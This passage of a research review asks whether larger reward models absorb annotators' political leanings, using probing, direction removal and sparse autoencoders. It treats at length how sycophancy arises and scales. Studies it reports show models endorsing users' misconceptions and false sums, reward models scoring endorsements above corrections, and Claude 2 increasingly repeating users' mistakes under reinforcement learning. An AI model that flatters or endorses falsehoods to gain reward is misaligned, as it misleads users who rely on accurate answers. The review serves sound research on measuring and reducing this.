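The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalizes large weights to limit overfitting. Fitting the probe doesn't change the reward model. The last step is to test the probe on answers that weren't used to fit it, preferably on other topics or by other writers. If the probe predicts the political lean of these answers well, θ gives a direction in the activations along which left- and right-leaning answers differ.

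Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, did this with three chat models of 7 billion parameters. They prompted each model to write a statement by each of 552 US politicians (the president and everyone who served in the 2019–2021 Congress). They then trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words, to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. Llama 2 has 1,024 of these heads. Political scientists calculate DW-NOMINATE scores from voting records, and the scores run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For politicians left out of the training, predictions from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores. More flexible, nonlinear probes did about equally well.

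To check whether the models had only memorized where each politician stands, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts about 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' slant, so the models seem to have a fairly general left–right direction.

A single direction may still not be enough to capture a reward model's political lean. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can mix up different concepts. The public reward models that Fulay and colleagues audited leaned left on nearly every topic except taxation, and a probe for overall lean would miss that exception.

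### Information that a model has but doesn't use

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. For example, in *Ideology as a Problem*, Xia, Tang and Li (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to classify tweets as left, center or right on twelve political topics, including migration and military force. The model labeled almost all of the tweets left, but on the two topics the researchers plotted, the activations in a late layer placed the three groups roughly in order.

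Xia and colleagues then used the activations to correct the model's output, training a few extra parameters on 20% of the labeled tweets for each topic. Accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, and from 47% to 67% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Part of this gain may come from learning how common each label is, but a measure that weights rare and common labels equally also rose, by 12 to 13 points. The researchers present the method as a way to match individual annotators, though they tested it only on the dataset's shared labels.

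This matters for reward models because their new output layer, trained on preference labels, can use political information that the original layer ignored. Usually the new layer is linear, so the score is *r* = *w*<sup>⊤</sup>*h* + *b*, where *h* is the final activation and *w* and *b* are learned. The average score gap between left- and right-leaning answers then splits into two factors:

$$\bar r_{\text{left}}-\bar r_{\text{right}}=\underbrace{\lVert\bar h_{\text{left}}-\bar h_{\text{right}}\rVert}_{\text{separation}}\times\underbrace{w^{\top}p}_{\text{weight}}$$

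Here *p* is the direction from the average right-leaning activation to the average left-leaning one, scaled to length 1. Separation is the distance between those two averages, and weight is how much the score rises per unit moved along *p*, towards the left. If the weight is zero, the reward model has no average slant, even though a probe could still identify every answer's politics.

Larger base models probably separate political positions better, whatever the annotators believed. Suppose a small reward model separates two positions by 2 units and gives that difference a weight of 0.08. The reward gap is then 0.16, which matches annotators who favor one side 54% of the time. A larger model that separates the positions by 4 units should learn a weight of 0.04 from the same labels. If its weight stays at 0.08, the gap is 0.32, twice what the annotators' choices support. A probe would be more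 accurate in the larger model with either weight.

Probe accuracy can also rise with model size because larger models have longer activation lists. This gives the probe more weights to fit, so it can match more chance patterns in its training examples. A control task measures this effect by training the same kind of probe on labels unrelated to the text. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the politicians' scores, the correlation fell to about 0.15, presumably staying above zero because they looked for the best of many heads. They also replaced each score *y* with sin(10*y*), a wavy function that doesn't correspond to any political concept, and the best heads still reached about 0.5. Party alone probably predicts much of that function, since most politicians' scores cluster by party. A comparison of model sizes needs such controls at every size, because the baseline may change with size.

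Another check is to train the probe on the base model. If it is as accurate there as in the finished reward model, pretraining supplied the information. Preference training could still have changed how much that information affects the reward, which probe accuracy doesn't measure.

The most informative check is to change the activations and measure the effect on the model's output. Kim and colleagues pushed activations along the probes' directions while the models wrote 1,134 short statements on nine issues. GPT-4o, whose ratings closely matched those of a politically balanced group of people, rated the statements' political slant. The strength of the push correlated with the rated slant at 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. Changes in the early and middle layers shifted the slant, but changes from the middle layers onwards had almost no effect, even though Vicuna's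 most accurate probe was in layer 24 of 32. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* also reports that a simple change to activations reliably shifted models' political answers in several languages.

These experiments changed what models write. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, considers it unclear how representations of political ideology contribute to a model's decisions, and a reward model's score is one such decision.

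### Removing a direction from a reward model

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) intervened on reward models, though not on political features. They tested five public models for biases related to length, hedging, the order of options, agreement with the user and the writing style of particular language models.

For each bias they built a direction from contrasting examples. For hedging, one version of an answer began "I'm not entirely sure" and the other stated the same answer directly. The direction *p* is the difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1. To remove it, they subtracted the part of each activation that lies along it:

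$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

Then they compute the score with the output layer as usual. If that layer is linear, removing the direction lowers the score by (*p*<sup>⊤</sup>*h*)(*w*<sup>⊤</sup>*p*). Adding more of the direction would raise or lower the score in proportion to *w*<sup>⊤</sup>*p*.

With this method, removing the direction always brings the average score gap to zero on the examples used to build it, because the direction is the difference between their averages. If someone built a political direction from the TwinViews statements, removing it would therefore be guaranteed to make a reward model neutral on TwinViews, on average. They would need to test on other text to get evidence that the removal works.

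In one such test, Fein and colleagues built a length direction from answers to 512 math questions and applied it to 807 others. The average strength of the within-question correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the reward models became slightly better at picking correct answers.

Two of the five reward models can be compared by size because both come from the Skywork project, share a training pipeline, and start from Qwen3 models. The table gives results before and after removing the relevant direction.

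| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the correct answer is concise | 79.3% → 78.9% | 84.9% → 84.5% |
| Accuracy when the correct answer is verbose | 67.5% → 75.9% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | 30.6 → −1.5 points | 23.1 → 1.8 points |

Both models penalize length, which Fein and colleagues think is an overcorrection from efforts to stop reward models favoring long answers. The larger model penalizes length slightly more (13.9 points against 11.8) and hedging less. It also favored a user's wrong answer less often on questions it could otherwise get right, 24% of the time against 43% for the smaller model. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that a larger reward model relies more on every unwanted feature.

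Removing the hedging direction from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model shrank the whole scale of its scores. The average gap between good and bad responses on a standard benchmark fell from 10.68 to 7.64, while accuracy stayed about the same. In a political version of this experiment, the raw gap could shrink by over a quarter for the same reason, so the experiment would need the same adjustment for scale as an audit.

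A single direction may also capture less of a feature in one model than in another. Fein and colleagues removed one direction, then trained a new classifier to detect what remained of the feature. They scored the classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For length, removing the direction lowered the AUC from 1.00 in both Qwen models to 0.66 in the larger one and 0.77 in the smaller one. If small models spread a political feature over more directions, removing one would understate how much they rely on it, and larger models would wrongly look more political.

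Agreement with the user was harder to remove without side effects. On one benchmark, after its direction was removed, the larger Qwen model accepted a user's wrong suggestion 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. But when the model was wrong and the user was right, it accepted the correction only 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. Removing a political direction could cause a similar problem. On climate change, for example, a direction that separates left from right may also separate accurate statements from inaccurate ones, so removing it could make the reward model worse at judging facts.

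### What the labels themselves reward

To use a probe, a researcher must choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a combination of a few active features, can suggest properties that nobody thought to test. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) sorts the features inside a reward model by whether they match human preference or go against it. One of the features that match responds to privacy, respect and responsible communication. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* searches a 7-billion-parameter reward model for the features that move the score most.

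Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, applied the idea to preference data directly. For each pair of responses they took the difference between two text embeddings, which are lists of numbers summarizing a text's meaning. They trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with about four active for any pair. A language model then described each feature in words, and another checked the descriptions on 300 new pairs. Finally, they estimated how each feature *z<sub>j</sub>* relates to the annotators' choices, controlling for the difference in length, ℓ:

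$$P(\text{first response preferred})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\ell)$$

On average across five datasets, these few features gave about two thirds of the improvement over guessing that a trained reward model achieved.

In the Community Alignment data, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found a likely reason, which was that sustainability had little to do with what the user had asked. An auditor who found the same pattern in a reward model might wrongly blame conservative annotators, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to mark down sustainability in general, including where it is relevant, even though nobody held that value or meant to teach it.

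The same dataset includes annotator identifiers and self-reported politics, so the researchers could also test whether a feature's appeal depended on annotators' political views. It did for five features: cultural or spiritual reflections, sustainability, community and social relationships, technology-based solutions, and food. Only some of these are usually considered political, which suggests that annotator ideology can appear in preferences about other topics too. With this many labels, though, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

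Annotators disagreed most about formatting. The estimated effect of writing in paragraphs instead of lists averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators, so about 18% of them preferred paragraphs. For sustainability, the figures were −0.28 and 0.22, so about 10% favored it.

These are correlations with choices, but Movva and colleagues also changed some labels and retrained. Visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly disliked refusals, even of harmful requests, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on their votes picked the right answer on a safety test 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 labels where the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. The base model was the same, so the labels caused the change. Reversing the labels where a political feature is strongest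 would test annotator ideology just as directly.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models before and after training on Anthropic's public preference data, which has 160,800 pairs. Both were versions of a 435-million-parameter model, one trained on three other datasets and the other on those three plus Anthropic's. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each response for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were "target" features, which the model should learn from the data. The rest were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which it might learn by accident.

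They then estimated how many points each feature added to a score, holding the prompt and other features constant. Harmlessness rose from −0.85 before training on the Anthropic data to +2.09 afterward, while eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Preference labels can evidently reverse what a reward model favors, at least in a model this small. The method could include political lean as another spoiler feature.

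A regression can't rule out that some unmeasured feature is responsible, so Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only a change in how positive a response sounded significantly predicted new disagreements.

### Measuring the change from base model to reward model

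To show that larger reward models learn subtler ideology, a study would have to compare models of different sizes, separate the effect of the labels from that of pretraining, and test whether the political feature changes the score. The table shows which of these requirements each of the five studies meets.

| Study | Compares sizes? | Separates labels from pretraining? | Tests an effect on the score? |
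|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | No | No | No, on generated text |
| Xia and colleagues | No, one model each from two families | No | No, on classifications |
| Fein and colleagues | One pair, 0.6 and 8 billion | No | Yes, but for no political feature |
| Revel and colleagues | No | Partly, since the earlier version is already a reward model | Only by rewriting responses |
| Movva and colleagues | Overall accuracy only, at 3 and 8 billion | Yes, by studying and changing labels | By changing labels, for refusals |

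On the Community Alignment data, the two model sizes in the last row had almost the same accuracy, 68.6% and 68.7%, but faint political patterns may not show up in overall accuracy.

Researchers still need to measure how much a political direction's effect on the score changes between the base model and the reward model, at several model sizes. A base model doesn't output a score, so they would need a stand-in, which they could make by freezing the base model and training only a new output layer on preference pairs with no political content. If removing the political direction from this stand-in changes the score gap between left- and right-leaning answers, the annotators' choices on political questions can't have caused the change.

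They would then train a pair of full reward models from the same base model, using opposite political labels, as in the missing experiment described earlier. Training can rotate the political direction, so they would need to find it separately in each model, using one set of political answers to find it and another to test it. They would also remove a few random directions to measure how much the score changes when the removed direction has no particular meaning.

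Suppose that removing the political direction reduces the left's advantage by 0.05 in the stand-in, by 0.21 after training on left-leaning labels, and by −0.11 after training on the reversed labels. The effect of a 54% lean in the labels is half the difference between the last two numbers, or 0.16. Their average is 0.05, the same as in the stand-in, so the 0.05 probably comes from the base model. If the 0.05 grew with model size and the 0.16 didn't, larger reward models would inherit more politics from their base models but learn no more from their annotators. The case for subtler learning would be strongest if small models showed no effect from a 52% lean while large ones, trained on the same pairs, came close to the expected 0.08.

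## Sycophancy as a test of what scale does

Nobody seems to have published the political version of these experiments, but researchers have tested models of many sizes for sycophancy, a similarly subtle pattern. To match a user's politics, a model has to work out from the prompt which side the user is on, recognize which side each response takes, and favor the response that takes the user's side. In some test prompts, the user states an opinion on the exact question, which makes this easy. In others, the user only mentions being a liberal, for example, and the model needs to know what liberals tend to think.

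If users are evenly split, only the combination of the user's politics and the response's politics predicts the label. Let *u* be +1 for a left-leaning user and −1 for a right-leaning one. The score gap between a left-leaning and a right-leaning response is then

$$r_{\text{left}}-r_{\text{right}}=s+a\,u$$

where *s* is the slant, which is the same for every user, and *a* is the reward for agreeing. Suppose the left-leaning response scores 0.60 higher when the user leans left and 0.28 lower when the user leans right. Half the sum of +0.60 and −0.28 gives a slant of 0.16, and half the difference gives an agreement reward of 0.44. The agreement reward isn't annotator ideology, because it favors whichever side the user is on.

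In real data, the two are easy to confuse. Suppose annotators have no political lean but 61% of the time pick the response that agrees with the user, and 70% of users lean left. The left-leaning response then wins 0.7 × 0.61 + 0.3 × 0.39 = 54% of comparisons. A small reward model that can't infer the user's views will learn a left slant of about 0.18, although no annotator favors the left. A more capable one will learn to reward agreement instead, so it will be less slanted and more sycophantic than the small one.

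Annotators' ideology can also look like sycophancy when they write the prompts they judge. A liberal annotator may write as a liberal and pick the liberal answer, while a conservative may write as a conservative and pick the conservative one. Both are following their own ideology, but the labels show only that the winning response matched the user's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that such labels produce more sycophantic reward models than labels from independent annotators, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, annotator ideology is one cause of sycophancy, even though sycophancy has no fixed political direction.

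### A trend that begins before preference training

The idea that sycophancy grows with scale comes from Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2022 tested language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In each prompt, a user briefly introduces themselves, revealing a view, then asks a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or language-processing research. Larger models chose the user's answer much more often. The number of reinforcement learning steps made little difference, and models without this training were about as sycophantic as the rest.

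In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM models on the same three sets of questions. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion one, and by another 10.0% from the 62-billion model to the 540-billion one. These are base models, which aren't trained on annotators' preferences between responses, so such preferences can't explain the increase. When the researchers removed the users' opinions from the prompts, the models no longer favored the answers that matched those opinions.

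Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may simply be better at identifying which answer matches the user's opinion. Perez and colleagues offer a complementary explanation that also does not involve annotators. They point to the internet text used in pretraining, which contains many conversations between people who already agree. A base model that continues such a conversation realistically will often agree too, and a larger one will more often identify the opinion to agree with.

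Instruction tuning, which uses example tasks and answers but no preference labels, also increased sycophancy. In the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, it raised sycophancy by 26.0%, more than making the base model nearly eight times as large did. Perhaps the model never learned from the examples to distinguish a user's opinion from an instruction.

The trend isn't universal, even among base models. On the questions about language-processing research, OpenAI's base models were barely sycophantic and didn't become more so with size. The 175-billion-parameter davinci agreed with the user about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of OpenAI's further-trained models of the same size were clearly sycophantic, and others much less so. Differences in pretraining text, prompt format or later training could each matter more than the number of parameters.

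Wei and colleagues also gave their models 2,500 obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Without a user's opinion, all but the smallest of the instruction-tuned models rejected the sums almost every time. When the user claimed to agree with a sum, models of every size tended to agree too, even the larger ones that otherwise rejected it.

A little more training reduced sycophancy. The researchers built examples from 17 public datasets in which a claim's truth was unrelated to whether the user believed it, and kept only claims the model already classified correctly. After 1,000 steps of training on a mixture made up mostly of these examples, the larger models rejected almost all the false sums, whatever the user thought, but the 8-billion-parameter model began to agree with all of them, possibly because it had never reliably distinguished true claims from false ones. On the opinion questions,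 sycophancy fell by 4.7% to 10.0%, depending on the model. Scale seems to have helped the models learn whatever rule the training data followed, including that the user's opinion is irrelevant.

All of these results concern models that write or choose answers. A reward model built on one of the larger base models would start out better at recognizing what the user thinks, but preference training determines whether recognizing it raises or lowers the score.

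### What annotators and a preference model reward

Annotators somewhat favor responses that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data on 23 features. These included which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They fitted a regression to predict the annotators' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Annotators were also more likely to choose the more truthful response.

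No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A preference of 56% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, which isn't much larger than the 0.16 for a 54% political lean. But agreement can matter whenever the user reveals a belief, whereas a lean on rent control matters only when rent control comes up. Preference data therefore contain many more labels relevant to agreement. A reward model that has become sycophantic may still have had too few relevant labels to learn its annotators' politics.

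Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model directly, the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. Its training data combined human judgments of helpfulness with AI judgments of harmlessness. For 266 common misconceptions, they compared responses that endorsed the misconception with responses that corrected it. The preference model scored the endorsement above a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure reflects persuasive writing as much as agreement, because the plain corrections gave no explanation, while each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

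Crowdworkers had similar trouble. They mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's misconceptions, so they weren't simply defending their own opinions, and they had no internet access. Their apparent preference for agreement is probably partly an inability to tell convincing falsehoods from the truth. A larger reward model could learn that weakness from their labels without learning anything about their values.

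Using the Claude 2 preference model's scores had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 responses made a policy model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. But during its own reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' mistakes and praised work because they liked it. It already did both when this training began. Sharma and colleagues tested only one preference model, so their study can't show what happens as reward models get larger.

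### How annotator bias becomes a reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when annotators' preference for agreement carries over to a reward model. They consider prompts that convey a false belief and divide the possible responses into those that endorse it, *y*<sub>1</sub>, and those that correct it, *y*<sub>0</sub>. A mixed pair contains one of each. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds that annotators prefer the endorsement:

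$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}\right]$$

Here *P* is the pooled preference, and the average is over the responses the policy model would write. If annotators pick the endorsement 62% of the time in every mixed pair, *B* is 0.49.

When a single score can fit the pooled preferences exactly, the average reward gap between endorsements and corrections equals *B*. *B* can be negative even when annotators prefer endorsements more often than not. Suppose the endorsement has a 60% chance of winning in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only a 1% chance in the tenth because it is very bad. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet *B* is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. The reward model learns to score corrections higher on average, because the endorsement's large disadvantage in the tenth pair outweighs its small advantage in the other nine.

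Real reward models don't fit perfectly, so Shapira and colleagues also derived a bound that allows for error. Let Δ be the average score of endorsements minus the average score of corrections. Let ε be the average difference between the reward model's predicted probabilities and the true ones on mixed pairs, and suppose that all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

$$\Delta(x)\;\ge\;B(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

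The division by δ(1 − δ) is there because log-odds change faster than probabilities, especially near 0 and 1. With probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, it amounts to dividing by 0.21. For a bias of 0.49, the bound gives:

| Average error ε | Error term | Reward gap is at least | Does the bound guarantee a positive gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.12 | 0.57 | −0.08 | No |

The guarantee holds only up to an error of about 0.10. A reward model with an error of 0.12 may still be biased, since it can err in either direction. For example, if it predicted that endorsements win 70% of the time in half the mixed pairs and 46% in the other half, its average error would be 0.12 and its reward gap would be 0.34.

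Shapira and colleagues state the bound for a reward model with unlimited data and capacity, but their proof uses only the predicted probabilities, so the bound also holds for a small model trained on a modest dataset. The same steps give an upper limit of *B* plus the error term. An error of 0.05 puts the reward gap between 0.25 and 0.73, and an error of 0.01 puts it between 0.44 and 0.54.

**A more accurate reward model should therefore reproduce its annotators' bias more faithfully, which can make it more or less sycophantic.** It will be more sycophantic than a smaller model that missed the bias, and less sycophantic than one that exaggerated it, as the smaller WorldPM models did with length. The same reasoning applies to ideology, with left- and right-leaning responses in place of endorsements and corrections.

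Users notice a reward gap only once it has changed a policy model's behavior. Under reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, a constant gap Δ multiplies the odds of endorsing the false belief by *e*<sup>βΔ</sup>, where β sets how strongly the reward counts. With a gap of 0.49 and a β of 5, a policy model that starts out endorsing the belief 20% of the time ends up at 74%, while one that starts at 1% ends up at about 10%. A larger policy model that is surer of the facts will therefore endorse the belief less often under the same biased reward, so a size trend in policy models is a poor guide to a trend in reward models.

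### Testing public reward models for agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how often such gaps occur using factual questions with a misleading hint, such as a user's belief that unused muscle turns into fat. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human preferences. The supportive responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer with "Are you sure?".

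So these reward models favored the correction on most prompts. The measurement may partly reflect style, because the researchers didn't control for differences in warmth, confidence or length that the two sets of instructions may have produced.

They then tested whether the gaps predict behavior. They divided the prompts by which kind of response the reward model scored higher on average, then used best-of-N with a different model writing the responses. As N increased, endorsements became more common on the prompts where the reward model had favored them and less common on the others. This is what the theory predicts, and the test was meaningful because the gap had to carry over to another model's writing. But the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses, so the result is unsurprising.

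Best-of-N depends on the very top of the score range, so average scores don't fully predict what it selects. It multiplies a response's original probability by *N U*<sup>*N*−1</sup>, where *U* is the share of responses that score no higher. With N at 32, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 23 times as likely, while one at the median is almost never selected. A reward model that scores corrections higher on average can still lead to endorsements being selected if the few highest-scoring responses are endorsements.

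Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried to remove the reward for agreement. They trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations to recognize sycophantic responses, then subtracted its output *S* from the reward:

$$\hat r=r-\lambda S$$

They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward. They tested feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. When best-of-N used UltraRM's ordinary scores, the selected feedback followed the user's taste more closely as N increased. With the penalty, it followed that taste less.

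Their probe also worked on political questions they had left out of its training. This suggests that UltraRM represents agreeing with the user similarly across topics, and that its sycophancy on politics needn't involve anything learned from political labels. Shapira and colleagues proved that, given a reliable detector of agreement, a penalty of this form is the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. If the reward gap is constant, the right penalty equals the gap. Fein and colleagues had less success removing a direction for agreement altogether.

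### How much agreement do annotators reward?

Agreement is often the right response. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. A language model graded the responses on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human graders on 92% of 299 examples.

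The researchers applied this to three sets of human preference data. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable than the alternative, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
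| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. With ties left out, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. These shares correspond to score gaps of about 0.35 and 0.10, though the gaps include the effects of anything else that tends to come with agreeableness, such as politeness or length.

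Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and mostly found where agreement is appropriate, which undercuts the claim that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter. That conclusion fits Anthropic's data and Community Alignment fairly well, but not Chatbot Arena, where the gap for invalid moral claims is larger than the gap for valid factual ones. Visitors to that site usually judge answers to their own prompts, so they may be rewarding responses that share their opinions, as Shapira and colleagues' conjecture would predict. The datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm this. From low to high stakes, for instance, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data.

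Annotators who reward only appropriate agreement can still produce a sycophantic reward model if the model can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones. Suppose 80% of users' claims are valid, and annotators prefer the agreeing response 65% of the time for valid claims and 40% of the time for invalid ones. The pooled preference for agreement is 60%. A small model that doesn't distinguish the claims learns a reward gap of +0.41 in favor of agreement for all of them, even the invalid ones. A larger model that does distinguish them learns +0.62 for valid claims and −0.41 for invalid ones. In this example, the small model learns sycophancy that nobody meant to teach, and greater capacity removes it by letting the model separate the two kinds of claim.

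Replacing the annotators with AI judges doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that might lead an AI judge to reward flattery, such as empathy and social harmony, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on judges' scores. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the judges' instructions emphasized these values than when they suppressed them. However, the researchers had picked the values because they might have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

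### Larger reward models that agree less

The few available comparisons don't show that larger reward models are generally more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues found a positive gap on similar shares of prompts for reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The three models differ in design and training data, which could hide an effect of size.

The two Qwen-based Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested make a cleaner comparison because they share a training pipeline. The table covers these two and three other reward models. It shows how often each one favored the answer the user suggested, on questions it could answer correctly without a suggestion.

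| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The larger Qwen model went along with fewer wrong suggestions and more right ones than the smaller model did. The gap between the two rates was 72 percentage points for the larger model and 41 for the smaller. This would be expected if the larger model were better at basing its agreement on whether the user is right. But the questions had correct answers, so the result may not extend to political opinions, where a model has no correct answer to compare the user's view with.

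Size also isn't the main source of variation in the table. The rate for wrong suggestions ranges from 24% to 58% among the three models with 8 billion parameters, and it differs less between the two sizes of Qwen. The AllenAI and Skywork models built on Llama differ by 27 points, so a similar base model doesn't guarantee similar sycophancy either.

*SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) also found a reversed trend, though it is weaker evidence than it looks. The study had six vision-language models of 450 million to 8 billion parameters score how well computer-generated portraits matched written descriptions of fantasy characters. The smallest model gave unjustifiably high scores 22.3% of the time, against 6.0% for one of the 7-billion-parameter models. The correlation between this rate and the logarithm of model size was −0.96.

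The sample is only six models, each from a different developer, and the smallest model strongly affects the result. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.71 and is not statistically significant. The study uses "sycophancy" to mean giving a high score without citing enough visual evidence. No user expresses an opinion, so the models have no one's views to infer, and the study is more informative about careless grading than about agreement.

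It is also uncertain how much sycophancy depends on working out a user's views. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 policy models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. But agreement also rose after a conversation with a persona other than the user asking the question, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Some of the increase therefore seems to be a general response to a social setting. Reward models may use the user's identity even less, since Elle's descriptions of respondents moved their scores so little.

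### Separating agreement from ideology across sizes

The early trend shows that some larger models are better at connecting a cue about a person with the side that a response takes. A reward model would also need to do this to pick up subtle political leanings. But the trend isn't evidence that larger models have learned which side their annotators favor, because the base models in Wei and colleagues' study had no preference annotators and the reward-model comparisons mostly use questions of fact.

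Researchers could measure both the slant *s* and the agreement reward *a* in one experiment by scoring the same pairs of left- and right-leaning responses after prompts from left-leaning users, right-leaning users and users who reveal nothing. Repeating this with reward models of several sizes would show how *s* and *a* each change with scale. If only *a* grew, the larger models would be giving more reward for telling users what they want to hear, and an audit with neutral prompts could miss it. If *s* grew, researchers would still need the twin models trained on opposite labels to find out whether the growth came from the annotators or the base model.

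The experiment should also vary who writes the prompts. With independent annotators and an even mix of users, a political lean in the labels should appear in *s*. If annotators judge their own prompts, the same political views could appear in *a* instead. A larger reward model might then learn a lot from its annotators' ideology and still look politically neutral on average.
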